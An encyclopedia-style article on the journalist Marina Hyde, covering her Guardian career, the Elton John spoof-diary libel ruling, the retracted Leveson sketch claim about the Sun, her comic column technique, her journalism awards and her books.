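# Marina Hyde: career as a Guardian columnist, author and podcaster

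## From the Sun to the Guardian, and two disputes over her work there

Marina Hyde (born 1974) is an English journalist best known as a columnist. She wrote for the Guardian from 2000 until 2 October 2026, usually humorously, about politics, celebrity and sport. She has published three books, *Celebrity* (2009) and two collections of columns, and has presented the podcast *The Rest Is Entertainment* with the author Richard Osman since November 2023. Ten days after her last Guardian column, she launched her own media brand, Always On, in a joint venture with the podcast company Goalhanger, as Tobitt reported in *Marina Hyde launches 'Always On' personal media brand backed by Goalhanger* (2026).

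Hyde read English at Christ Church, Oxford, according to Penguin Random House's biography page, *Marina Hyde*. She was temping as a secretary, mainly at financial firms, when her agency asked whether she would answer telephones for a while on the showbusiness desk of the Sun, Rupert Murdoch's News International tabloid. She thought it sounded better than working at another bank. Interviewed by Turvill (2022) for *Marina Hyde on the art of writing a column*, she recalled making herself a fixture there by doing odd jobs such as research and finding pictures, and said she would never have had the confidence to train as a journalist. One of the people she temped for was Sean Hoare, a showbusiness reporter who later spoke out about phone hacking at the News of the World, the Sun's Sunday sister paper.

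The byline "Hyde" also dates from those years. Her surname was Dudley-Williams, and she explained in an April 2017 Guardian column that her real name had been too long to fit across a single column of the Sun.

The Sun sacked Hyde after its editor, David Yelland, discovered that she had been exchanging emails with Piers Morgan, who edited the rival Daily Mirror. The journalist Bill Hagerty gave this account in a 2004 article for The Independent, *The Piers Morgan that you won't read about in the newspapers*. He added that Morgan gave evidence for Hyde at an internal inquiry and insisted that the emails were private and had not compromised her professionally.

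Hyde joined the Guardian in 2000 as a diary reporter. In a British newspaper, the diary is a column of short, gossipy items about politicians, broadcasters, writers and other public figures. A small staff gathers the items from tips, parties and phone calls, and usually writes them as if passing on a faintly embarrassing story about a mutual acquaintance. The items may be frivolous, but they are still reporting, and the events in them must have happened.

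Hyde gradually took on more columns until she was writing three a week, on sport, celebrity and politics. The celebrity column was called Lost in Showbiz. She also wrote "A peek at the diary of...", a smaller feature in Weekend, the Guardian's Saturday magazine. Each piece was a spoof private journal in which Hyde made up a celebrity's secret thoughts. One of them led to a High Court case against the Guardian.

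### Elton John's diary

On 5 July 2008 the Guardian published a spoof diary of Sir Elton John, a dozen or so lines at the foot of page 16, credited "As seen by Marina Hyde". Its narrator has sung "Happy Birthday" to Nelson Mandela at a party whose purpose, he says, is to let white celebrities have their pictures taken cuddling the guest of honour. The next night he welcomes the same crowd to his annual White Tie and Tiara Ball, in aid of his Aids charity. He admits that everyone there could afford simply to donate the money, but says they would not turn up for anything less than a preposterously lavish evening. The guests buy new dresses, the sponsors spend hundreds of thousands on the decorations, and everybody grins in the magazines. "Once we've subtracted all these costs, the leftovers go to my foundation," says the narrator, who calls the method "care-o-nomics".

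Both the ball and the birthday party were real events. In the High Court judgment, *Elton John v Guardian News & Media Ltd*, Tugendhat (2008) recorded that sponsors underwrote all the costs of the ball, so all the revenue from tickets, auction lots and pledges went to the Elton John Aids Foundation. The 2008 ball, the tenth, had raised some £10 million and brought the total to more than £38 million. The Guardian did not dispute these facts. If Hyde's sentence about leftovers was a statement of fact, it was therefore a false statement about a charity's accounts.

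John's first letter of complaint went out two days after publication, and a libel claim followed in August. A libel claimant has to tell the court what the words meant. John's lawyers argued that an ordinary reader would take the piece to mean that he cared so little for the foundation's aims that he held the ball knowing only a small remnant of the takings would reach good causes, and that he used the evening to meet celebrities and promote himself. They also claimed an innuendo, a meaning that only readers with some extra knowledge would pick up. The programme for the ball carried John's assurance that every penny raised went to the foundation, and his lawyers argued that a guest who had read this and then read the diary would conclude that he was lying. They also sought aggravated damages, arguing that Hyde knew the words were false. That part of the claim took up seven of its eleven pages.

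The Guardian did not try to prove any of this true, and could not have done so. It argued instead that Hyde's piece meant that a lavish celebrity ball was a distasteful and wasteful way to raise money, because all the money spent on it should have gone to the foundation. The paper was ready to defend this opinion as fair comment, the defence that then covered honest opinions on matters of public interest. Hyde said in a witness statement that she held this opinion.

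Nearly everything therefore depended on how a jury might read the words. In 2008 juries still normally tried libel cases. If one side asked for an early ruling on meaning, the judge decided only whether the words were *capable* of bearing the meaning that the claimant alleged. The judge applied the standard of a reasonable reader, who is neither naive nor unduly suspicious. If no such reader could take the words that way, the allegation did not go to a jury.

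John's barrister, William McCormick, had a respectable case on this point. He accepted that nobody would think John had written the diary, and that readers would recognise an attempt at humour (a snide one, in his view). But he said the piece was full of true things that Hyde meant readers to believe, including the singing, the ball and the photographs in *OK!* magazine. It took real facts and put words in John's mouth to reveal his true attitude. A reader who had believed the first two paragraphs had no obvious point in the third at which to stop. McCormick also cited earlier rulings that judges should be generous in deciding what a jury might make of words, and that a joke should be judged by how readers take it, not how the writer meant it. Gavin Millar, for the Guardian, answered that the statements about money were as obviously unreal as the authorship, and that the whole piece was teasing.

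Mr Justice Tugendhat gave judgment on 12 December 2008. He favoured neither side in principle, because wrongly rejecting a meaning deprives a claimant of the chance to clear his name, while wrongly allowing it burdens a publisher with an expensive defence and so interferes with free expression. He then considered the context. Hyde's heading presented the words as John's own diary, "as seen by" a journalist, and since nobody could believe that, readers knew from the first line that the piece was ironic. It appeared in Weekend, a 104-page colour magazine with sections for fashion and for food and drink. Tugendhat accepted that serious writing could appear there, but said it was not where the Guardian put its news.

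The remaining issue was the sentence about leftovers. Tugendhat pointed out that, read literally, it deducted what the guests had paid for their own dresses and diamonds from the total. No charity's accounts could work like that, and a reader who noticed this would understand that the sentence was a joke. His main reason, however, was how newspapers behave. Anyone who believed John was misusing charity money would have had a very big story, and a reasonable reader would expect to find it "without humour, and explicitly, in a part of the newspaper devoted to news". The innuendo claim failed even more clearly, because a guest who knew of John's promise would have to suppose that the Guardian had uncovered a fraud and chosen to report it as a joke.

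Tugendhat was also uneasy about how John's side had framed the claim. If a claimant strains to read a serious factual allegation into mockery, the publisher cannot possibly prove it, and the claimant can then say the writer must have known it was false. He saw this as a real risk to the right to free expression under the European Convention on Human Rights.

His order was milder than most reports suggested, because the claim would fail only if John didn't put forward a different meaning in time. John instead sought permission to appeal, which the Court of Appeal refused in March 2009. He had until 27 March to contest the refusal, Amos reported in *Elton John ends action against The Guardian* (2009). John confirmed that he would take the matter no further, according to *Elton John refused leave to appeal*, a notice from 5RB, a barristers' chambers specialising in media law.

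Alan Rusbridger, then the Guardian's editor, said the paper was sorry that John had "lost his sense of humour", according to *Elton John loses landmark irony libel case*, a report of the judgment by the law firm Pinsent Masons. In December 2009 Hyde wrote a second diary in John's name.

### How far the ruling goes

Two years before the judgment, the Daily Mail had paid John £100,000 over a story about the same ball. It had falsely claimed that he forbade guests to speak to him unless he approached them first. Ponsford (2008), in *Guardian v Elton John libel judgment is victory for irony*, listed that payment among several John had won from newspapers. An accusation of bad manners was, on its face, milder than one of a charity keeping back its donors' money, but the Mail had published its story as fact.

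Tugendhat held, roughly, that a publisher is safe when a reasonable reader, reading the words in context, would not take the damaging part as a statement of fact. Humour, a heading and where the piece appears in the magazine can all help to show that, but none is enough by itself. A writer who slips a believable false accusation into a funny column can still lose. Damian Crosse, a libel lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Elton libel defeat opens way for US-style parody defence, says expert*, called the case groundbreaking and thought it brought English law closer to American law, under which libel claims over satire very rarely succeed. He also warned editors that the decision depended on its own facts and did not excuse inventing satire at celebrities' expense. The chambers' own case note, 5RB's *John v Guardian News & Media Ltd*, welcomed the result as a victory for satire but left open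 where courts would draw the line in the next irony case. The cautious reading is better, because Tugendhat applied the ordinary test of meaning to an unusual text and did not create a "parody defence" that a defendant could invoke by proving that the piece was a parody.

He also left other questions undecided. The Guardian had argued that the diary mocked celebrities in general and could not defame John. Tugendhat provisionally disagreed, because readers could still see that the criticism was aimed at John even though it was written in his voice. He was inclined to let a jury hear the fair comment defence, but no jury ever did. The court held that the diary did not accuse John of what he had sued over, but never decided whether Hyde's opinion of the ball was fair comment.

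The reasoning assumes too much about where readers expect serious allegations. *Private Eye*, the British satirical fortnightly, has for decades printed invented diaries and real investigations in the same issue, so its readers need something other than the publication to tell them apart. Someone who follows a link to a spoof online doesn't see the rest of the magazine. In Hyde's case, the heading and the absurd sums would probably have been enough to show that the piece was a spoof without the magazine around it, but a drier parody might depend more on its surroundings.

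Later use of the ruling supports the view that it concerns readers more than jokes. Collins (2012), in *Another candle in the wind for Sir Elton*, wrote that the ruling had since helped to defeat claims over many humorous articles and broadcasts. He named none of them, and he was the senior editorial lawyer for The Times, which had an interest in saying so. The one case he described did not involve humour. During a series on tax avoidance, The Times had printed John's photograph next to a report on an accountant who, it wrongly said, had once worked for him. It did not say that John had avoided tax. John sued, and the same judge dismissed the claim because no reasonable reader of The Times would have drawn the meaning he alleged.

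The Defamation Act 2013 has since changed much of the law that applied to the case. It ended the presumption of jury trial in England and Wales, replaced the defence of fair comment with one of honest opinion, and required claimants to show serious harm to their reputation. Judges now usually decide what the disputed words meant, and they still ask, as Tugendhat did, what a reasonable reader would have understood in context.

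### The front page of 23 November 2011

Three years after the judgment, Hyde was writing sketches of the Leveson Inquiry, the public inquiry into press conduct that the government set up after the phone-hacking scandal. A newspaper sketch is a comic eyewitness account of a public event, most often a day in Parliament, and normally runs beside a straight report of the same event.

On Monday 21 November the actor Hugh Grant gave evidence, and the inquiry's live video showed one of its junior barristers sitting to the left of the picture, apparently gazing at him. People on Twitter joked about "the woman on the left", and newspapers took it up; Townend (2011), in *Public inquiry by tweet part 2*, traced how the joke travelled from there into the hearing room. In her sketch of Wednesday 23 November, which began on the Guardian's front page, Hyde took the barrister's side ("how dare counsel pay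 attention?"). She also wrote that the Sun had, the day before, "sent a reporter to doorstep" the barrister, meaning to turn up at her home uninvited and ask for an interview. Hyde wrote that this was routine for the Sun, but that others might think it the equivalent of "blowing a giant raspberry" at the inquiry, and she added a cruder comparison involving the judge's desk. Pugh printed the passage the same day in *The Sun denies Guardian's Leveson doorstep claims*.

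The Sun had not sent a reporter. According to the transcript of the Leveson Inquiry's *Morning Hearing on 23 November 2011* (2011), Rhodri Davies, counsel for News International, disputed the story almost as soon as the hearing opened at ten. He said that the Sun had neither doorstepped the barrister nor sent anybody to try, and that the error troubled his clients less than Hyde's inference that they did not take the inquiry seriously. Lord Justice Leveson asked for a copy of the paper and read it on the bench. Gillian Phillips, the Guardian's head of editorial legal services, had only just learned of the complaint and promised an answer by lunchtime.

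She gave one shortly after half past twelve. She told Leveson that the story was incorrect and that the Guardian would publish a correction and apology, online that day and at the head of its corrections column in print the next. It would also cut the two offending paragraphs from the web version. She apologised to the inquiry for taking up its time, but did not explain how the claim had got into the piece. Leveson thanked her and said it would have been better if the claim had not been there in the first place.

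*Guardian apology to Sun over Leveson doorstep claims* (Pugh, 2011) quotes the published text in full. The apology addressed both of Davies's complaints, withdrawing the claim about the visit and apologising for "any suggestion" that the Sun had meant disrespect to Leveson or his inquiry. The Guardian had already apologised to the Sun once that year over its coverage of the hacking scandal, in July, when it corrected a front-page report about how the Sun obtained a story concerning the family of Gordon Brown, the former prime minister.

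The Sun had already sent what Phillips called a strongly worded complaint, and it then reported the apology under a headline that called the claim a "smear". According to Roy Greenslade, who wrote about the press for the Guardian, the Sun's managing editor Richard Caseby also sent Rusbridger a toilet roll with a note.

The Guardian had now defended one false statement by Hyde as far as the Court of Appeal and given up another in about two and a half hours, partly because the procedures differed. John had to satisfy a court that the words could carry a particular defamatory meaning. The Editors' Code of Practice, which most national newspapers then accepted, allowed them to be partisan but required them to distinguish comment from fact and to correct significant inaccuracies promptly. Under that rule, the Sun needed only to show that the visit had not taken place.

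The two sentences also differed in how their humour worked. In the diary, the false statement was itself the joke, and a reader who believed that John deducted his guests' diamonds from the takings would have missed it. The joke about the Sun depended on the claim before it, since the raspberry is funny only to a reader who believes that the reporter went. Hyde specified a day, a newspaper and a person, with nothing to suggest invention. Tugendhat's tests also suggest that the claim would be read as fact, because it was an explicit allegation in a part of the paper devoted to news, and the humour began only in the next sentence. Readers expect exaggeration in a sketch's descriptions and comparisons, but they still rely on the writer for what happened.

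Fair comment would not have protected the passage either, because that defence required the opinion to be based on true facts. McCormick had argued that Hyde's comment in the diary was based on distorted facts, but Tugendhat thought this argument failed because it depended on the factual reading he had already rejected. The sketch, however, could only be read as stating a fact. If a Sun reporter really had gone to the barrister's door, the raspberry would have been Hyde's opinion of a real event, and she could have kept it.

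## Columns on politics and sport, and the prizes they won

The Leveson sketch contained a reporting error. Hyde's columns were less likely to contain one, because they mostly commented on events that other journalists had already established, and readers came to them for her view of the news. In 2022 she told Turvill that she started each column from an empty document quite early in the morning and normally finished in two or three hours, usually in her study at home.

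Hyde never wrote a column in order. She typed phrases as they occurred to her and moved them around the document until, as she put it, something staggered out of the mess. She told the Irish Times (2022) that her first drafts were mostly gaps where she knew jokes would go. She put the best jokes near the top in case readers gave up before the end. She told Turvill that her work was a trade, not an art, and that she could always fill the space in time, even if she hated what she had written.

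She also avoided revising too much, because she wanted a column to sound like somebody talking, with colloquialisms and "some bad grammar" left in. One of her editors told Turvill that the desk rarely touched her copy except when the lawyers required it, and that she was "not terribly keen on being watered down". If an editor objected that a joke was in bad taste, she argued for it. She judged a joke by how she would feel if she had to justify it to the person it was about.

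Hyde was perhaps more relaxed about the lawyers than she should have been. She told The Irish Times that there was almost always a way to reword a joke so that readers would "understand exactly the same thing" without her ending up in court. This is doubtful as an account of libel law. The Elton John case depended on what a reasonable reader would understand, and new wording that conveys the same accusation is no safer than the old. Rewording does help when it turns an accusation of fact into an opinion about undisputed facts, which may be what she had in mind.

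### Politics by way of something else

Hyde found her voice writing about sport and celebrity before she found it in politics. She thought her political writing began to work only when she stopped trying to be worthy and deferential, during the uproar over Brexit. She told The Irish Times that her thinking was associative, and that she could hardly watch sport without being reminded of something in the House of Commons the week before. She also had a practical reason for using these comparisons in print, saying that people like football, films and pop music but hate politics, so they would rather get their politics through something they like. In a 2022 talk reported by Forge Press, the University of Sheffield's student newspaper, she said that she wanted political writing to shut fewer people out. She preferred references to the Marvel films to references to what the Liberals were doing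 in 1983.

She also believed that politics had actually come to resemble show business. Her main example was Donald Trump, a reality television star who became president. At Sheffield she added a British example, the talent-show judge and producer Simon Cowell. He once planned to hold referendums on a television programme, and both Gordon Brown and David Cameron courted him. On this view, her years of writing Lost in Showbiz had prepared her fairly well to cover politics.

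In 2016, Hyde used a joke about laundry to explain why people had warmed to Theresa May. Cameron had resigned after the Brexit referendum, and the Conservative contest to succeed him had come down to May and Andrea Leadsom. Hyde took the joke from Katharine Whitehorn, a columnist who wrote comically about domestic life, and cheerfully called it "a pure lift". Whitehorn had asked readers whether they had ever gone back to the laundry basket for something dirty because it was now cleaner than anything else they owned. Hyde thought the same had happened with May. She had not improved in the few weeks since the referendum, but the other candidates had fallen away, and people who would have been appalled by the idea of her at the start were now relieved to have her. The joke makes this point more quickly and memorably than a political correspondent's review of each candidate would.

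### Boris Johnson, teacher

Jones (2023), in *You couldn't make it up*, a blog review of Hyde's collected columns, called Boris Johnson their arch-villain and listed many of the things she had compared him to, including a "radioactive haystack" and "an Oxfam donation bag torn open by a fox". Hyde told The Irish Times that she came up with these by looking at pictures of Johnson on Google Images and letting her eyes drift until he looked like something else. They are good caricatures, but they describe only his appearance, so someone who voted for him could laugh at them and still vote for him again.

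Hyde uses other jokes to make a claim. In one column she listed Johnson's occupations, among them journalist, novelist, urban planner and diplomat, and wondered "is there anything he CAN do?" People usually ask whether there is anything a gifted person can't do. By changing "can't" to "can", Hyde presented an impressive CV as a list of jobs done badly.

The best passage Jones quotes is from October 2021, when Hyde wrote that Johnson had spent most of the pandemic as the sort of teacher who wants to be cool. He messes up his hair and calls the pupils "mate". He high-fives them for right answers but says that in many ways there are no wrong ones, and he won't send anybody to the headmaster. He tells the class to tear the introduction out of their pandemic textbooks, as Robin Williams's character does with a poetry book in *Dead Poets Society*. He claims to hate teaching because he is "about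 freedom". He rides a dirt bike and raps Cardi B. The passage ends with "Chaperones a school trip where 47 pupils die."

Most of these sentences have no subject. Hyde told Turvill she liked to keep this bad grammar, and it is useful here because the reader falls into the rhythm of a list of harmless affectations and reaches the deaths without slowing down. She also argues that Johnson's wish to be liked, which had served him well as a politician in ordinary times, made him unfit to enforce rules that kept people alive. Everything before the last sentence illustrates that wish, but the passage doesn't establish that anybody died of it. Hyde took that as known, and a reader who believed that the government had managed about as well as any other might find the portrait funny but would find the ending unfair.

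### The man who did not want to watch

Hyde entered three columns in the 2019 Sports Journalists' Association (SJA) awards. The first was about Tiger Woods winning the Masters golf tournament that April. The second, from June, was about men who complained about coverage of the Women's World Cup. The third, from September, was summarised by Press Gazette as being about Theresa May's decision to give a knighthood to the retired cricketer Geoffrey Boycott despite his conviction for domestic abuse.

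The World Cup column had the headline "Pity the poor man who's had the Women's World Cup shoved down his throat", and its comedy comes largely from taking the complaint seriously. Hyde listed the ways football had been forced on him, which included "being on TV" and "being on a website he normally looks at". The word "shoved" implies violence, but her examples left him little to complain about, since he could have changed the channel.

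The man had asked how sexist people would think it if there were a men's World Cup, which already exists and which most people just call the World Cup. Hyde called this one of the "four great civil rights questions of our era", alongside when white people would get a history month, when International Men's Day was, and whether it was time for Straight Pride. By grouping the four, she implied that each comes from somebody who already has what he is asking for and has stopped noticing it. When the man said he would much rather watch a parks match on a Sunday morning, she replied that she would also rather he did.

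This column is more tightly reasoned than most of the Johnson jokes, but Hyde chose her opponent, a composite man who makes the worst version of his own case. Someone could instead have argued that broadcasters were giving the tournament more time than its audience justified. That argument would have been duller and easier to answer, but the column doesn't address it.

In 2021 Hyde used a football story to write about the government. England's men had lost the European Championship final on penalties, and some very young players published apologies for missing theirs. Hyde thought it absurd that they should feel obliged to, when ministers would not even acknowledge "vast and lethal mistakes, much less say sorry for them". Jones quotes the sentence in full, and it contains no joke. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a minister who admits to a fatal error may have to answer for it at an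 inquiry and a footballer who misses a penalty will not, but that risk would also make the minister's admission worth more.

### "Tone is everything"

Hyde told Turvill that tone decides whether anybody reads a column, which she thought rather unfair. Writers with interesting things to say had often put her off by getting the tone wrong. But a writer who got the tone right could have nothing to say, "i.e. loads of my columns", and sometimes people didn't notice and liked it anyway, which she called "an awful sleight of hand".

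She ran herself down throughout that interview, so the remark is hardly a confession, but it describes a real weakness in comic journalism. In *Funny Voice Videos*, a 2021 piece for the London Review of Books, Connolly wrote mainly about comedy sketches on social media and did not mention Hyde, but she traced the sketches' manner to an old habit of the British press. She wrote that newspapers have long published pieces in "funny voice", in which the writer puts on an exaggerated persona and strings together Christmas-cracker puns, always with a clear topic but rarely with a clear point. Connolly also objected that such comedy flatters its audience. She cited Michael Frayn, who had complained more than half a century earlier that British satire no longer made people laugh at themselves and had settled on "a standard target" instead.

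Some of this fits Hyde. When the Conservative minister Jacob Rees-Mogg said that nothing he had seen had changed his mind about Johnson's ability to deliver Brexit, Hyde wrote that he should have gone to "MonocleSavers", a pun on an optician's advertising slogan. The joke is corny, and Rees-Mogg's own words were more damaging without it. Hyde also told The Irish Times that she wanted to be a friend to the reader, forming "a gang of 'us' laughing at 'them'". Connolly could have used that as evidence, since Guardian readers who enjoyed a column about Rees-Mogg were unlikely to recognise themselves in it.

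The charge of hiding behind a persona is weaker. Turvill asked Hyde whether the columnist was a character, and she said that it must be her, since she didn't have time to invent anybody else and felt no urge to be a contrarian. Connolly's complaint suggests a test that doesn't depend on her word, which is whether a reader can say afterwards what the writer was arguing. The passages about the laundry basket, the teacher and the penalties pass, as does the World Cup column. The passage about the Oxfam bag fails, and Hyde has written many like it.

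Hyde defended her comedy by telling The Irish Times that, since she had started mostly trying to tell jokes, she had been able to make "much more serious points". She was funny at the top of a column, she said, and then stopped the music, like a DJ scratching a needle, for "a little serious bit at the bottom". She put her best jokes at the top because some readers never reach the bottom, but she did not mention that those readers would miss the serious bit.

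Hyde's admirers disagree about how serious her columns are. Townsend (2022), in *What Just Happened?! by Marina Hyde*, compared her with the critic Clive James, who occasionally stopped joking to say something profound, and praised her political commentary as "non-stop hilarious". Jones found real passion in many of the columns, including those on the murder of the MP Jo Cox and the Manchester Arena bombing. In 2021, in the week that news of Sarah Everard's murder broke, a stranger followed Hyde and shouted abuse at her. Hyde rarely wrote about herself, but she wrote about this incident because such things happened to women so often.

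Hyde did not think "for one second" that her columns had any effect. She said that Jonathan Swift was an amazing satirist, but that *A Modest Proposal* had changed absolutely nothing. She thought a column could comfort people, however. Her view concedes much to Connolly, who thinks satire should ideally aim at change, and it undersells the World Cup column, which gives readers an argument they could use on somebody else.

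### What the judges said

Award judges worried about this much less. Hyde won the comment category of the British Journalism Awards, run by the trade publication Press Gazette, in 2019, 2020 and 2021. *British Journalism Awards winners, pics and video 2021* (Tobitt, 2021) confirms that the 2021 award was her third in a row. A photograph from the ceremony shows her with the presenter, Jeremy Vine, and one of the judges, Richard Caseby, who is presumably the same man from the Sun who sent the toilet roll after her Leveson sketch.

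The awards had some 560 entries in 2019, and according to Press Gazette (2019) the panel judged them on revelation, journalistic rigour and public interest. A comic columnist can't offer much revelation, and the judges instead praised Hyde for finding a different way into a subject everybody else was covering. Her winning entry that year included "Poor Prince Andrew is 'appalled' by Epstein. Let that be an end to it", a headline in which she pretends to accept what she is attacking, as she does in the World Cup column. A year later the judges came close to answering the charge that she has nothing to say. In Press Gazette's *British Journalism Awards winners 2020* (2020) they wrote that her work "may seem flippant, but it is perfect for this period of politics". This defence is a little odd, because it makes the merit of her writing depend on the politicians. One of the columns that Press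 Gazette's *Comment Journalism* lists for that second win hardly needed the defence, because its headline was an outright claim that Johnson was too frightened of his adviser Dominic Cummings to sack him.

Hyde also won at the Press Awards, a separate set of prizes for national newspapers. Society of Editors' *Congratulations to the winners of the Press Awards* names her as Political Commentator of the Year for 2019. She won again for 2020, and Society of Editors' *Congratulations to the winners of the Press Awards for 2020* also records a commendation as a broadsheet columnist, for columns with "far greater impact than the most learned editorial". Hyde herself thought that columns changed nothing, and the judges gave no example of the impact. They did mention her writing on Marcus Rashford, the footballer she called "worth a hundred ministers", but it was he who campaigned for free school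 meals.

The London Press Club gave Hyde its Edgar Wallace Award in 2020, partly because she had just won two prizes from the Sports Journalists' Association.

| Prize year | Awards | Category | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | British Journalism Awards (Press Gazette) | Comment Journalism | "clever, innovative and consistently on the ball" |
| 2019 | Press Awards (Society of Editors) | Political Commentator of the Year | "a much-needed injection of humour into politics" |
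| 2019 | British Sports Journalism Awards (Sports Journalists’ Association) | Sports Columnist | None in the announcement |
| 2019 | British Sports Journalism Awards (Sports Journalists’ Association) | Sports Writer of the Year (John Bromley Trophy) | None in the announcement |
| 2020 | London Press Club | Edgar Wallace Award for Writing or Reporting of the Highest Quality | "Ten out of ten for industry as well as quality" |
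| 2020 | British Journalism Awards (Press Gazette) | Comment Journalism | "Surreal times need sometimes surreal writing" |
| 2020 | Press Awards (Society of Editors) | Political Commentator of the Year | None in the list of winners |
| 2020 | Press Awards (Society of Editors) | Columnist of the Year – Broadsheet (highly commended) | "captures the mood of the nation with her usual panache" |
| 2021 | British Journalism Awards (Tobitt) | Comment Journalism | "skewers her targets with a fluent savagery" |

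Hyde won the Comment Journalism category at the British Journalism Awards three times and won two prizes at the Press Awards. Biographies often confuse these wins. One on the bookselling site AbeBooks credits her with three consecutive wins as Commentator of the Year at the Press Awards, and two as Political Commentator of the Year at the "Society of Editors Awards". The names are easy to confuse, particularly because Press Gazette runs the British Journalism Awards, not the Press Awards. Newspapers supply the judges for the Press Awards, so Hyde's rivals were voting for her, while Press Gazette recruits its own panel of 60 to 80 judges. Her run at the British Journalism Awards ended after 2021, and the later winners on Press Gazette's list are Camilla Long, Matthew Holehouse and, in 2024, Duncan Robinson.

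### A first for women in sports writing

The Sports Journalists' Association announced that Hyde was the first woman to win Sports Writer of the Year in the competition's 43-year history, and the first to win its columnist's award. Press Gazette applied the 43 years to both awards, which is slightly wrong. The association's list of past winners starts in 1976 for Sports Writer but only in 1999 for Columnist, so the columnist's award had existed for only twenty years.

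The list also suggests why the first gap lasted so long. Hugh McIlvanney, Ian Wooldridge, Patrick Collins, Paul Hayward and Martin Samuel won or shared the top prize in 26 of the 42 years listed before Hyde, which left few chances for anyone else, and for much of that time national newspapers employed very few women to write about sport. These reasons don't fully explain the gap, though, because Hyde had been at the Guardian for nearly two decades by 2019. The SJA noted in its own commentary on the results that she and Alyson Rudd of The Times, the first woman to win the feature-writing prize, had both "clocked up the years" before receiving a prize.

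Nine of the 27 winners in 2019 were women, up from two the year before, and the news reporting and broadcast journalism prizes also went to women for the first time. Women's sport was getting more attention too. The Daily Telegraph had launched a section devoted to it that March, and the SJA named the Telegraph its newspaper of the year. Two of Hyde's three columns were about how men in and around sport treat women, and judges may have been more receptive to them than they would have been a few years earlier.

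The SJA wondered at the time whether 2019 would "go down as a blip". In the four main writing categories that women won for the first time that year, every winner from 2020 to 2023 was a man.

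## The three books

All three of Hyde's books grew out of her Guardian columns. The first, *Celebrity: How Entertainers Took Over the World and Why We Need an Exit Strategy*, reworks material from Lost in Showbiz into chapters with a running argument, rather than collecting the columns. Random House published it in spring 2009, a few months after Elton John lost his libel case against the Guardian. The 256-page paperback followed in April 2010, according to Penguin's page for the book.

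### *Celebrity* (2009)

Hyde took her terms from the military. "Exit strategy" was a familiar phrase from the Iraq war, and in a 2009 interview with the NZ Herald she called the problem "mission creep", the gradual expansion of an operation beyond its original purpose. Entertainers who had once just performed and done some charity work on the side were now visiting Baghdad, joining foreign policy think tanks and advising on problems they knew very little about.

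She thought politicians and stars each had a reason to go along with this. Politicians hoped to share the stars' popularity, because the public criticises a president much more readily than an actress. George Bush, she said, had refused to announce an aid initiative for Africa unless Bob Geldof stood next to him. The stars had become rich and famous without feeling as valued as they had expected, and wanted to be taken seriously. She thought a million-dollar donation would have been useful, but they didn't want just to give money.

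One of her examples was the former Spice Girl Geri Halliwell, whom the United Nations had made a goodwill ambassador. Hyde said anybody could learn as much as Halliwell knew about maternal healthcare in Africa by reading a pamphlet. Another was Sharon Stone, who held a press conference with the Israeli president, Shimon Peres, to raise awareness of the need for peace. Hyde hated the idea of "raising awareness". She said most people had already heard that peace was desirable, and that anyone who needed Stone to explain it "shouldn't be allowed to vote".

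The best example is Madonna's benefit for Malawi on the lawn of the UN headquarters in New York, which turned out also to promote a new Gucci shop. Each guest received a Gucci bag worth $800, the figure Hyde gave for Malawi's annual output per person. Her point is close to the one the Guardian said she was making in the Elton John diary, but this event was real.

Hyde told the NZ Herald that celebrities of this kind were "doing more harm than good", but her examples show only that the stars were vain and badly informed. To show harm, she would need some reason to think that Malawi would have done better without the party, and John's ball, which was at least as extravagant, had raised millions. Hyde wanted celebrities to give silently, but then they would give only their own money and wouldn't attract donations from others. She was more persuasive about which causes they choose. She said that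 they avoid anything radical, controversial or likely to offend fans at home, so the attention they attract goes to the least threatening causes.

Hyde also made an exception for the actress Joanna Lumley, whom she called "more informed than most government ministers". Lumley had campaigned for years to let Gurkha veterans, Nepalese soldiers who had served in the British Army, settle in Britain, and the government had just given in. The exception suggests that Hyde objects to ignorance rather than fame, which undercuts her suggestion at the end of the same interview that celebrities should all go back to their day jobs. Her later praise for Marcus Rashford's campaign on school meals fits the Lumley exception much better than it fits the book's subtitle.

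The exit strategy is thin. Hyde joked about raising £50,000 for an academic study to find one. Failing that, she wanted the media to give less attention to stars who strayed outside their field, readers to laugh at them more, and world leaders to stop courting them. But editors and leaders benefited from these stars, and she offered them little reason to change.

Reviewers mostly accepted the thesis but disagreed about whether it was enough for a book. Bonnick (2009), writing in the University of Glasgow's student newspaper, found the book very entertaining but thought Hyde's targets were too easy, which became wearisome over 250 pages. He saw a serious criticism of a whole culture's obsession with fame behind the sarcasm and wished she had written more of it. He added that people often tried to turn columns into books, but it rarely worked.

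Thompson (2009), in *Celebrity, By Marina Hyde*, had nearly the opposite reaction. He disliked the "clunkily demotic introduction" but thought the book improved as Hyde got used to the length and began to build arguments over chapters instead of paragraphs. He singled out the long passages on Scientology, Kabbalah and film stars in the Middle East peace process. His account is the more useful one because he placed the weakness at the start, where the book was most like a string of columns.

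Thompson's own complaint was that the book left out people famous only in Britain, such as the model Jordan and the singer Kerry Katona. He thought the aim was to sell it in America. Hyde's column, Lost in Showbiz, had been very funny about how such people compared with international stars. He also praised the column for showing Guardian readers how much fun they were missing by ignoring celebrity gossip. That is hard to reconcile with what Hyde told the NZ Herald, which was that her columns gave an "alternative take" and did not feed the obsession with celebrities.

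The most favourable review came with the paperback, when Christopher Hirst wrote in The Independent's *Celebrity, By Marina Hyde* that the book would be sensational satire "if it were fiction". Hyde did take most of her material from the celebrities themselves. The singer Steven Tyler, for example, had checked himself into rehab for sore feet and explained that he had an album to record and then a tour, to which Hyde added, "Bunions permitting."

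Hyde has written one book on celebrity, *Celebrity*, the only one Penguin Random House lists. Her other two books, both from Guardian Faber, are general collections. Some profiles, including Five Books' *Books by Marina Hyde*, mistakenly credit her with two books on celebrity, perhaps because somebody counted the hardback and the paperback separately.

### *What Just Happened?!* (2022)

Faber (2022) announced the first collection that February as *Dispatches from Interesting Times* and said it would cover the Cameron, May and Johnson eras. By the time it came out on 6 October, "Interesting" in the title had become "Turbulent". Johnson had resigned, and the prime minister was Liz Truss, who announced her own resignation two weeks later. Guardian Faber, an imprint that the newspaper shares with Faber, published the book. The hardback has 480 pages, according to Library Supply's *What Just Happened!*.

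To choose the columns, Hyde had to go back through everything she had written since 2016. She told Turvill that she hated reading her own work and usually hated a column by supper on the day she wrote it. Reading the columns six years later was worse, and she wanted to tell the author to shut up for being so histrionic. In her introduction, which Jones quotes, she wrote that other people might imagine they were writing the first draft of history, but she felt she was "just sticking a pin in a moment".

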